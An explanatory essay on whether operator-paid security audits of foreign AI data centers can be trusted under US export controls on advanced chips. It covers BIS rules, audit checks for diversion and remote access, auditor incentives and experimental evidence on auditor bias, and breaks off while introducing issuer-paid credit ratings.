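# Auditor independence when data-center operators pay for their own security audits

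## What a data-center security audit is and why independence matters

A data-center security audit is an examination of a computing site by people who do not run it. Auditors visit the site, test its locks and networks, review its records, and report whether it meets conditions set by another party. For some foreign data centers, the United States government sets those conditions. It lets them hold advanced AI chips (also called accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models) if the operator, the company that runs the data center, secures the chips, accounts for them, and prevents barred users from using them.

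In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An audit on these terms is operator-paid. The worry is that the auditor has a financial incentive to keep the company as a customer.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of controlled goods, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern who may receive controlled items and for what use. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for building and running frontier AI models, military and civilian. In a 2024 release, BIS itself emphasized advanced chips "critical for military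 advantage".

When a chip goes to Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur rather than China, BIS does not object to most of what a data center there might do with it, but it has two concerns.

Diversion is the movement of chips to a place, owner or use that the export authorisation does not allow. In its crude form, servers clear customs and then leave again by truck. Since 2024, US authorities have been looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, diverted AI chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so suppliers now need a licence that Commerce will probably refuse, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nobody has publicly established that the diversion happened. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*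 noted that Megaspeed rejects the allegations and calls itself a lawful business.

The other fear is remote access, in which a customer, typically one who rents capacity, uses a data center's chips over a network without ever holding them (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A company in Shenzhen could train a model on ten thousand accelerators in Malaysia without any of them leaving the data center. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR, since the seller ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 it moved away from that position with a rule on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

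The rule's threshold for "large" works out to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, an older generation, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch. A big site could cross it with a small fraction of its capacity.

Smuggling and remote access call for different evidence. A count that finds every chip in place is good evidence against smuggling but no evidence about remote access, because an operator could rent every accelerator in the building to a barred company and still pass the count.

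### The example site

The example here is an invented data center with 35,000 accelerators, which matches the ceiling that the Commerce Department set in November 2025 for each of two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the approvals on 19 November. Both came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not spell out and which BIS undertook to monitor. The word "equivalent" suggests that the ceiling is an amount of computing power. If so, a company that bought weaker chips could hold more than 35,000 of them, and an auditor would have to convert the chips to GB300 equivalents before counting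 them.

That many chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 and Humain have since come under different rules. In July 2026 BIS decided that two Emirati AI companies could receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the change, and Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names the companies as G42 and Core42. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Just Security objected that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce had put on earlier shipments, and that only a "first batch" had reached G42 before the change. The objection is fair about the licence conditions, but the July rule left in force the EAR's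 separate restrictions on end uses and end users, and BIS later placed its remote-access control among them. Humain got no comparable relief, so the Saudi approval is now the closer model for a site that holds its chips subject to conditions.

The example site belongs to neither company. Its auditor charges $1 million a year, or a little under $29 per accelerator, and keeps 30% of the fee ($300,000) as profit. The fee and the profit margin are assumed for the arithmetic and don't come from a real contract.

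### What the auditor does on site

An auditor could test the precautions that G42 has described. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the company locks down its sites, builds them only with hardware from Western countries, keeps the computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling, screens customers, staff and visitors, and records what happens inside closely enough to spot unusual computing loads.

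The auditor counts the chips first because that is the easiest step. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so the example site would have roughly 490 racks. The auditor matches the serial numbers of the chips the exporter shipped against those in the racks. The operator's own register is not a suitable starting point, since an operator who had sold some chips would also have edited the register. Any missing chip needs a record that explains its absence, such as a repair return or a disposal record. The operator's management software can supply most serial numbers in an afternoon, but relying on it means trusting the operator's software, so the auditor also has to take some servers out of the racks and inspect the hardware.

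If m of 35,000 accelerators are missing, a random draw of 300 serial numbers includes at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − m/35,000)^300. That is 95% if 350 accelerators (1%) are missing and 26% if 35 are missing. The formula holds only if the auditor draws the sample, because an operator who can steer the auditor to particular aisles can reduce the probability to zero.

Physical and network security takes longer to audit. The auditor tries doors, compares badge logs with camera footage, and traces cables. If the operator claims that the computing network is not connected to the camera network, the auditor should try to reach a server from the camera network.

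To check staff vetting, the auditor picks a sample of names and asks for each person's background check. The names should come from the badge log, because a sample drawn from the personnel list would miss any contractor left off it. G42, for instance, does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers, and a breach of that policy would show up in the badge records.

Checking customers is the hard part of the audit. A barred company is unlikely to sign up under its own name, so the auditor has to take a sample of accounts and trace who ultimately owns them. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that exporters now have to find out whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a data center's customers. The restriction also covers a permitted customer who trains models on behalf of a barred one. Ownership records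 wouldn't reveal that arrangement, so the auditor also needs usage records. For example, a ten-person consultancy whose account kept 4,000 accelerators busy for six weeks would need to explain that usage, even if its ownership records showed no problem.

This is harder still because those 750 older chips equal only about 2% of the accelerators at the example site, and fewer of the site's newer chips would reach the same threshold. Chips already installed can need a fresh authorisation if the operator starts selling their capacity to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so an audit on opening day is little evidence of compliance on day 200. BIS also adds up the capacity of separate sites that operate as one, as Morrison Foerster pointed out, so an auditor with access to one building may be seeing only a third of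 a customer's use.

Some audit checks have a definite answer, such as whether the equipment with a given serial number is in the rack. Most of the others require judgment. The auditor has to decide how far up an ownership chain to look, whether a gap in the logs has an innocent cause, and whether one unlocked door should be reported as a finding or only mentioned in a footnote. An auditor who wants to keep the client rarely needs to lie, because they can end an inquiry one step early, which to an outsider looks much like an ordinary decision to limit the work.

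### Declarations, certificates and government inspections

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of assurance, and a requirement that fails to specify one may get the cheapest.

A self-declaration is an operator's own account of its security. For example, G42's spokesperson told Semafor that the company's security frameworks offer "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". That may well be true, but it remains a self-declaration until someone outside the company verifies it.

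A certification is a finding that a product, system or organisation meets a published standard. It usually rests on an outside examination, but it covers only what the standard covers. For example, G42's data centers use encryption to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. A certificate under that standard is evidence that the encryption works as specified. It doesn't show who the customers are or whether the chips are still in the building.

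Public employees carry out government inspections, and they do not depend on the operator for fees. In export control, US government staff conduct end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as stated. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who could take part in these checks. But there are few such inspectors, and they can enter a foreign site only as far as the host country permits.

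A third-party audit falls between these. An organisation that is neither the operator nor the authority relying on the result checks the site against the conditions that apply to that particular site.

### Who pays, who relies and who gets hurt

Five parties have a stake in the report. The operator wants to keep its chips and customers, and the auditor wants to be paid and hired again next year. The chip exporter, which may be Nvidia or a company that builds servers around its chips, wants to keep selling. But BIS will now presume that an exporter knew of a violation if the data center cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. After the Megaspeed news, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked, "Did Nvidia know their client", according to The Korea Times. BIS wants accurate information about the site. The host government wants the investment and may be closer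 to the operator than to Washington. The chairman of G42, for example, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

BIS relies on the report and the operator pays for it, which is a common arrangement. A house buyer, by contrast, usually pays the surveyor and bears the loss if the survey is careless. At the example site, the party that pays for the audit does not bear the harm from a careless one. Suppose the auditor finds that a customer renting 3,000 accelerators has a hidden parent company in China. If the auditor reports it, the operator loses the rent and perhaps its right to the chips, and the auditor may lose a contract worth $300,000 a year in profit. If the auditor lets it go, both carry on as before, but the United States is harmed because the company gains computing power that BIS was trying to deny it.

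Someone may find out later, but in the Megaspeed case about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting, and the penalty fell on the data-center company and firms linked to it. An auditor would be penalized only if the rules were deliberately written to allow it.

If BIS can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, an operator that needs the US government's goodwill has reason to hire a strict one, because only a strict auditor's approval would help persuade BIS. G42 was advertising its security while its licences were held up. If BIS cannot tell the difference, a lenient auditor's clean report earns the same goodwill with less risk of an unwelcome finding.

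Auditors distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if they are unbiased, so that their conclusion follows from the evidence and would have been the same whoever paid. They are independent in appearance if they have no tie that would make an informed outsider doubt this. An auditor whose firm also sells consulting to the operator may be honest and unbiased but still not appear independent. An auditor can also have no visible tie to the operator and still soften the findings in the hope of getting future work from it.

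BIS cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so in practice it has to judge independence by appearance, including the fee. If it judges wrongly, it may rely on a weak audit. Suppose that one operator in ten is breaking its conditions, and that auditors never accuse an innocent one. If auditors catch eight violators in ten, a clean report lowers the chance that the site is in violation from 10% to about 2%. If they catch only two in ten, the chance falls to about 8%, so BIS learns very little, even though the two reports may read exactly the same.

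Anyone who writes an audit requirement can try to raise the catch rate by changing who pays the auditor, limiting how long one auditor serves, imposing legal liability for missed violations, or using government inspectors. Would any of these changes make a clean report from the example site worth believing?

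## What US export rules require to be checked, and by whom

A clean report is evidence only for the claims that the auditor tested, so anyone writing an audit requirement for the example site first needs a list of those claims. BIS has included such lists in five rules since 2024, and it has changed its mind about who should do the checking. Only two of the rules called for an outside tester. BIS never enforced the one that covered data centers, and under the other, the tester examines chips in the United States before they ship.

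### Government vetting before the chips ship

In September 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User (VEU) program to foreign data centers, so that approved ones could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The program already allowed companies in China and India that the US government had vetted to receive some controlled goods. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required a data center to disclose its current and potential customers and any dealings with blacklisted organisations, describe its security and its rules for employee access, and state how much computing power each use would need.

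Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State judged each application together. They could ask to visit the site before deciding, and the operator had to agree to later visits by US officials. The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely.

After approval, the operator had to report to BIS every six months, listing the chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, and describing what each customer was doing with the site's computing power. The customer descriptions were best suited to catching remote access, which a chip count cannot reveal. BIS also treated the application as a continuing promise, so the operator had to report any material change promptly.

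The operator supplied all of this information. BIS could test it by reviewing records or visiting, but it planned visits only "as necessary" and set no schedule. BIS mentioned outside auditors only in an example, which listed "third-party monitoring" among the security measures an applicant might describe. BIS expected about ten applications, so a few officials could get to know the sites fairly well. Even so, an operator that had sold 350 chips could keep them on its inventory with little risk of being caught until someone inspected the site.

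### The yearly attestation that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and divided approved data-center operators into two groups. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a "universal" VEU could build data centers in most of the world under a single approval, while a "national" VEU could build only in specified places and up to a specified scale.

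Both groups had to meet BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which required data centers to comply with NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for information systems, to the standard of FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and High is its strictest level. BIS added nine more controls from the catalogue. Every year a third-party assessment organisation had to attest that the data centers complied, and BIS had to have access to the attestation.

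The assessor needed FedRAMP's accreditation and recognition, and had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. Both conditions concerned competence. BIS did not specify in the guidelines who chose the assessor, who paid it, or what other business it could do with the operator, so the assessor's independence depended on FedRAMP's own rules for assessors.

The attestation covered only the NIST controls, and BIS left several other duties to the operator alone:

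- On 1 February and 1 August each year, the operator had to account for the chips at each facility, including any that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.
- It had to check and monitor its customers, and keep the records for five years.
- It had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country.
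- If it failed to meet any requirement, it had to notify BIS itself.

At the example site, an assessor would have tested the locks, logs and networks, while the operator counted its own 35,000 accelerators and vetted its own customers. Their duties overlap a little because the NIST catalogue includes controls on staff screening and equipment inventories. But an assessor can confirm that an operator keeps an inventory without comparing it with the exporter's shipping records. On smuggling and remote access, BIS would still have relied on the operator's word unless it used its right to audit the records and facilities.

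There is no practical evidence on whether the attestations would have caught anything. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists 15 January 2026 as the date the security duties were due to begin. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and, as Holland & Knight noted, also abolished the data-center VEU program.

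The guidelines are still a useful model for anyone drafting an audit clause. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the government had in practice kept applying many of the same controls through bilateral deals and individual cases. An operator negotiating a licence today may meet conditions much like those of 2025, whether or not they include the assessor.

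### An independent lab for chips bound for China

BIS brought a third-party test into force on 15 January 2026 for sales of some older chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to refuse licences for these chips by default. It now decides case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including having a qualified lab in the United States review every shipment before export.

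The lab measures properties such as memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), a score BIS calculates from a chip's speed and arithmetic precision. It then certifies that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated in its application. The lab can test a sample of each batch, and it chooses the sample itself, so the exporter cannot pick out chips that will pass.

BIS also set independence requirements for the lab. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company from China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. It may not hold an ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, or gain anything from the sale except "the fees they are paid for their testing service".

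That last phrase exempts the tie that threatens independence in an operator-paid audit. In the introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that labs give unbiased assessments because they "must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". A lab that earns most of its income from one exporter has such a tie, but it would still pass the rule's test.

The exporter chooses the lab and gives its name to BIS. BIS did not state who pays, though it is most likely the exporter. It set no limit on the fee, the share of the lab's income the fee makes up, or how many years a lab can work for the same exporter, and it did not mention other work the lab might do for the exporter. If a lab also had a large consulting contract with the exporter, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was a "financial stake". Since every shipment needs a test, an exporter that ships monthly is a regular customer.

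BIS might also not learn about failed tests. The lab sends its certificate to the exporter, which submits it to BIS. The rule does not require the lab to tell BIS about a batch that failed, or the exporter to disclose that it tried another lab first.

BIS can disqualify a lab "at any time and for any reason". Any exporter using that lab then loses the case-by-case review until it names a replacement. An exporter therefore risks delay if it hires a lab that BIS distrusts, and a lab that passes the wrong chips could lose all its work of this kind. BIS can detect such errors fairly easily, because another lab can measure the same chips again. The threat of disqualification would be weaker against a security auditor. If an auditor stopped tracing a customer's ownership one company too early, for example, BIS would have to redo the investigation to find the error.

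BIS asked for much less evidence about the data center that receives the chips. It wrote in its summary of the rule that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the conditions require only that the exporter describe the recipient's physical security. The exporter must also send BIS the recipient's own description of its customer checks and a list of intended remote users from China and other listed countries. BIS promised to routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but no independent lab or auditor has to visit the site.

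The difference has a practical reason. A lab can test a chip once, in the United States, with its own equipment, but an auditor of a Chinese data center would need to return repeatedly, and Beijing might not let an American firm in at all. That reason is weaker where the host government wants the chips and has promised to protect them.

An auditor whose only client was the operator would pass the lab's independence test. An audit clause for the example site that borrowed the test would therefore allow that dependence, even though BIS has approved the wording.

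### Approved companies in the UAE

In July 2026, BIS vetted companies instead of shipments for the UAE. The Federal Register list of recipients that need no licence for advanced chips includes G42, Core42, UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

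BIS did not include an audit condition in this rule. The approvals apply to companies rather than to the buildings an auditor would have to visit, and the address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved". Vetting of this kind gives good evidence about who the operator is and how it has behaved so far, but not about where the chips are a year later. The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 would be a natural time for BIS to ask for an audit report.

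### Customer checks passed down the supply chain

Under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. If we assume a round 60,000 TPP for each accelerator at the example site, 200 accelerators would reach that limit. They would fill fewer than three of the site's roughly 490 racks.

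The limit applies to "aggregate" computing power, so it appears to cover all such customers combined. Ten Chinese customers using 21 accelerators each would together exceed it, but an auditor who looked only at the largest accounts would miss them.

Suppliers ask the data center about its customers, and BIS expects the data center to check them, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The supplier must obtain and keep records of those checks, as National Law Review explained. It must also warn the data center that a later switch to restricted customers would need BIS's permission. Data centers that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence.

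Some reports go straight to BIS. The rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt only if the supplier reports the transaction. Elsewhere, a data center can exceed the limit if the restricted customers use the computing power exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. This exemption depends on an online report, according to Holland & Knight. An auditor would find exclusive use hard to verify, because a cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. The auditor would need detailed usage logs as well as the customer's contract.

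When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers how well that country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These factors are useful evidence about the country, but a country with good controls can still have a badly run data center.

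Nobody in this chain is independent, since the supplier profits from the sale and the operator from the rent. The supplier does risk penalties, though. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes having reason to know something or being aware that it is highly probable. Morgan Lewis pointed to a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter was penalized $140 million on that basis, and advised data centers not to take "false comfort" in self-certifications. In May 2025, BIS had already issued guidance telling companies to scrutinize data centers above 10 megawatts more closely, and the example site would use about 100.

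A cautious supplier might therefore insist on an independent audit before shipping to the example site, and would have more reason to if BIS stated that a good audit report counts towards the supplier's duty to investigate. Law firms' summaries of the November rule do not list a third-party security audit among its duties, but summaries leave things out, so a drafter should check the rule itself. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so anyone who wants an audit requirement can ask for one.

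### Secret licence terms and proposed laws

A licence can contain conditions that are not in any public rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, generally bars BIS from releasing licences and applications unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release serves the national interest. Most licence terms are therefore secret, and some licences may already require a third-party audit without outsiders knowing.

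Because the conditions are secret, a bank, customer or foreign official who receives an audit report may not know what the auditor checked. The auditor may truthfully write that the site meets every condition, but those conditions might include customer checks or cover only physical security, such as fences and cameras. A reader should ask the operator for the conditions along with the report, and be wary of relying on the report if the operator refuses.

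Congress could make some of these checks public and mandatory. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would expand BIS's statutory authority over remote access. WilmerHale noted that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then issued the November rule without one. Operators could therefore argue that BIS exceeded its powers. An audit requirement written into the licence for the chips would probably be less open to that argument than one that rests only on BIS's control over computing services.

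Another bill, the Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to report diversion to BIS. Location checks would make smuggling from the example site harder to hide and the auditor's count easier. They would not help identify a barred customer who rented chips that never moved. The bill as introduced did not call for independent auditors. Any bill the outgoing Congress fails to pass lapses when its term ends in January 2027.

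### The claims to verify at the example site

The table assumes that the example site is in a country where the chips need a licence, such as Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, and that its licence adds no audit condition. "Restricted" customers are those that are from China or another arms-embargoed country, or have a parent company in one.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor needs | Who checks it now |
|---|---|---|
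| All 35,000 accelerators are on site, apart from documented repairs and disposals | The exporter's serial numbers, matched against racks that the auditor chooses; repair, resale and disposal records | The operator; US officials if they visit |
| The chips are the models that the licence allows | Model numbers read from opened servers and compared with the licence | The exporter; independent labs test only the H200-class chips sold to China |
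| Intruders cannot reach the chips in person or over the network | Door tests, badge logs, camera footage, and attempts to cross from one network to another | The operator; BIS may review its written description |
| Nobody with unescorted access has a barred background | Names taken from the badge log, with the background check for each | The operator |
| The operator knows who ultimately owns or controls each customer | Ownership records traced to the top for a sample that includes small accounts | The operator; the supplier collects records of its checks |
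| Restricted customers together use no more than 12,000,000 TPP, unless BIS has licensed it | Usage logs added up by ultimate owner, including use at linked sites | The operator; the supplier asks before shipping |
| No permitted customer is training models for a restricted company | Contracts, usage logs, and an explanation for each unusually large or long job | The operator |
| Any exempt recommender system does nothing else | Logs of the programs that ran, including at night and at weekends | The operator; BIS receives an online report |
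| The operator has told BIS about every violation and relevant change | Incident logs and customer records compared with what BIS received | The operator; BIS sees only what it receives, unless it visits |

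## How payment by the audited company changes the auditor's judgment

The operator itself checks almost every claim in that table. Suppose a licence for the example site required an outside auditor to test all the claims, but let the operator choose and pay that auditor. Four things could then go wrong. The auditor might hide a violation for fear of losing the client. The operator might have tried several firms until it found a lenient one. The auditor might be selling the operator other services and not want to lose that income. Or the people doing the audit might sincerely come to see the site as the operator sees it.

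These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies. A heavy fine may deter an auditor who is knowingly hiding a violation, but it has little effect on one who believes there is nothing to hide. Anyone drafting the requirement therefore needs some idea of which problem is largest.

### Fear of losing the client

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated the quality of a financial audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem in the client's records and reports it. Better training and more days on site mainly help the auditor discover problems. The fee mainly affects whether the auditor reports them, although an auditor who would rather not report a problem can also avoid finding it.

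An existing client is worth more to an auditor than a new one because the auditor already knows how the company works. In its first year at the example site, the auditor has to learn how the badge system records visits, which accounts belong to which customers, and where the operator keeps its repair records. A rival would have to learn the same things, so the current auditor can charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the operator, and the difference is its future client profit.

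Competitive bidding doesn't remove this profit. Firms that expect profitable later years will bid below cost for the first year, which accountants call low-balling. The winner recovers its loss only if the operator keeps it on, so a low first-year bid can be a warning sign.

At the example site, the auditor makes $300,000 a year in profit. If it expects to keep the client for five more years, an adverse report that ends the relationship costs it $1.5 million. (Discounting the later years at 10% would bring this down to about $1.1 million.) Let p be the chance that someone later exposes a false clean report, and L everything the auditor would then lose, including fines, damages and other business. An auditor who cares only about money reports the violation if

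p × L > $1.5 million.

If the chance of exposure, p, is 5%, the loss from exposure, L, has to exceed $30 million, or 30 times the yearly fee. If p is 30%, $5 million is enough. A small audit firm might not have $30 million to lose, so raising the chance of exposure would do more than raising the penalty.

The value of p also depends on the claim, because a false chip count is much easier to expose than an ownership search that stopped too early. An auditor that followed the formula would check chip counts strictly and customer ownership loosely, and its report would still look conscientious.

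The formula also assumes that the operator is certain to drop an auditor that reports a violation. If the chance is one in two, the auditor's expected loss from reporting is $750,000 and the required penalties halve. And the formula treats the false report as a single act, but a violation that lasts five years takes five false reports. With a 5% chance of exposure each year, the chance over five years is about 23%, and a penalty of roughly $6.6 million would be enough.

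The calculation also leaves out professional norms. Many auditors would report a hidden Chinese parent company whatever they stood to lose. Bribery, however, could make an auditor less likely to report. If the 3,000 accelerators rented to that hidden company earn an assumed $2 an hour each, they bring in about $53 million a year. An operator willing to break the law could offer the auditor many times $1.5 million and still profit.

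The most important factor this calculation omits is the auditor's reputation with other clients. DeAngelo argued that a large auditor is more trustworthy because it has more to lose if a false report for one client comes to light. Suppose the example site's auditor has 20 other clients, each worth $1.5 million in future profit. Losing them all would cost it $30 million, which equals the whole penalty needed at p = 5%, even without a fine.

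Some evidence from company accounts supports her. *Does Size Matter* (2000), a study of how individual audit offices treat their biggest clients, found that auditors of potentially distressed companies were more likely to warn publicly that the company might not survive when the client was large. Large clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that give managers room to adjust reported earnings. If fear of losing a big fee made auditors lenient, we would expect the opposite. The study attributes the pattern to auditors protecting their reputations.

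This probably does not carry over to data centers. A listed company has investors who may sell its shares if they distrust its auditor, so it has a reason to avoid a discredited one. A data-center auditor's other clients would be operators, some of whom might welcome an auditor that overlooks problems. The auditor's reputation counts towards L only if BIS, or a chip supplier worried about its own liability, refuses reports from an auditor that has signed a false one.

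### Income from other services

An operator can legally reward its auditor by buying other services from it. Firms able to audit a data center often also sell penetration tests, compliance advice and staff training. If the example site buys $2 million of these services a year from its auditor, at the same 30% margin, the auditor's yearly profit rises by $600,000. The auditor's loss over five years from an adverse report then rises from $1.5 million to $4.5 million.

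| Chance that a false report is exposed | Penalty needed, audit fee only | Penalty needed, with $2 million a year of other work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | $90 million |
| 30% | $5 million | $15 million |

Income an auditor earns from other work for the operator, such as training, is easy to miss because limits on audit fees don't cover it and the audit report doesn't mention it. It also lets the operator put pressure on the auditor less visibly, since letting a training contract lapse just after a bad report doesn't look suspicious the way dismissing the auditor would.

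Arthur Andersen sold the energy company Enron large amounts of consulting while auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of US-listed companies from selling their audit clients several other services. Economists still disagree about whether the ban was needed. Its critics argue that an auditor who also advises a company knows it better and can do both jobs more cheaply. That argument has some force for data centers, because a firm that has tried to break into a network understands it better than one that has only read the diagrams. But if the same firm designed the network's defenses, its auditors would be judging their colleagues' work.

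### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Shopping for auditors can produce false clean reports even if every auditor is honest. If each auditor catches 80% of violators, an operator that is breaking its conditions has a 20% chance of a clean report from a single auditor. If it can try three and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). With five, it is 67%.

The report is then worth less to BIS. In the earlier example, where one operator in ten was breaking its conditions, a clean report from one such auditor left a 2% chance of a violation. If the operator tried up to three auditors and submitted the best report, the chance is about 5%, and BIS can't tell the two cases apart unless it knows how many auditors the operator tried. These figures assume that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. If they would all miss the same well-hidden customer, trying more auditors helps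 the operator little.

To shop for a lenient auditor, an operator has to learn the likely result before it commits to a firm. Security firms make that easy by selling "readiness assessments" before the formal audit, and an operator can decline to hire a firm whose assessment was harsh. BIS's rule for testing chips bound for China allows the same kind of shopping, because it doesn't require anyone to report a failed test.

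When operators shop for lenient auditors, they also change how auditors behave over time. A firm that keeps losing work after strict assessments will notice why, and lenient firms will win more work and grow. The market can therefore become more lenient even if no auditor decides to cheat.

### Unconscious bias

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that auditors often don't know when they are being lenient. They called the process moral seduction, in which professionals with a conflict of interest can become compromised without realizing how far it has gone.

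In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether working for the audited company changes an auditor's judgment. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, with an average of five years' experience, five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The auditors decided whether each company's accounts complied with the rules. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in it. Nobody's pay or job depended on the answers.

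Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Over 20 borderline decisions, it means about six approvals instead of four. The company's auditors also leaned towards the company when asked for their own view of the right accounting, but that difference was not statistically significant.

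The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect and overstates it in another. The participants had good reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse. Even the company's auditors rejected its accounts 71% of the time. But the researchers chose cases that were hard to call, and bias has less effect on clear-cut questions, such as whether a serial number is in the rack.

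Two further experiments tested whether money could correct the bias. In the first, 112 paid volunteers, who were not auditors, worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the experimenter their honest estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

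The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Agents confident enough to bet extra money on their estimates were no more accurate than the rest.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some a share of their side's gain, and others a chance of future business from their client, as an auditor does. Agents on the flat fee were still biased towards their client. With 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and an agent in a negotiation is more partisan than an auditor. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a fixed, guaranteed fee would be enough to prevent bias if the auditor continued to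 see the operator as its client.

In the last experiment, all the agents received flat fees, and some never met their clients. The private estimates of the agents who never met their clients favored those clients by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents. The gap could plausibly be chance, but it suggests that the bias comes from the relationship with the client.

Moore and colleagues doubted that legal penalties would help much. A penalty works only if the auditor recognises that the report is wrong, and it is distant and uncertain, while the client is present. If they are right, a larger penalty (L) would deter knowingly false reports but not sincere mistakes. A higher chance of detection (p) might do more, because repeat inspections would catch both.

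### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Researchers can compare decades of credit ratings with whether the bonds defaulted. This makes ratings a better test of how much fees increase leniency in a real market than laboratory experiments, which can't settle the question.

A credit rating is a grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, from triple-A downwards. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch assign most of them. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, but in the 1970s the big agencies began charging the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. An issuer-paid rating resembles an operator-paid audit because the payer wants a good result and outsiders rely on it.

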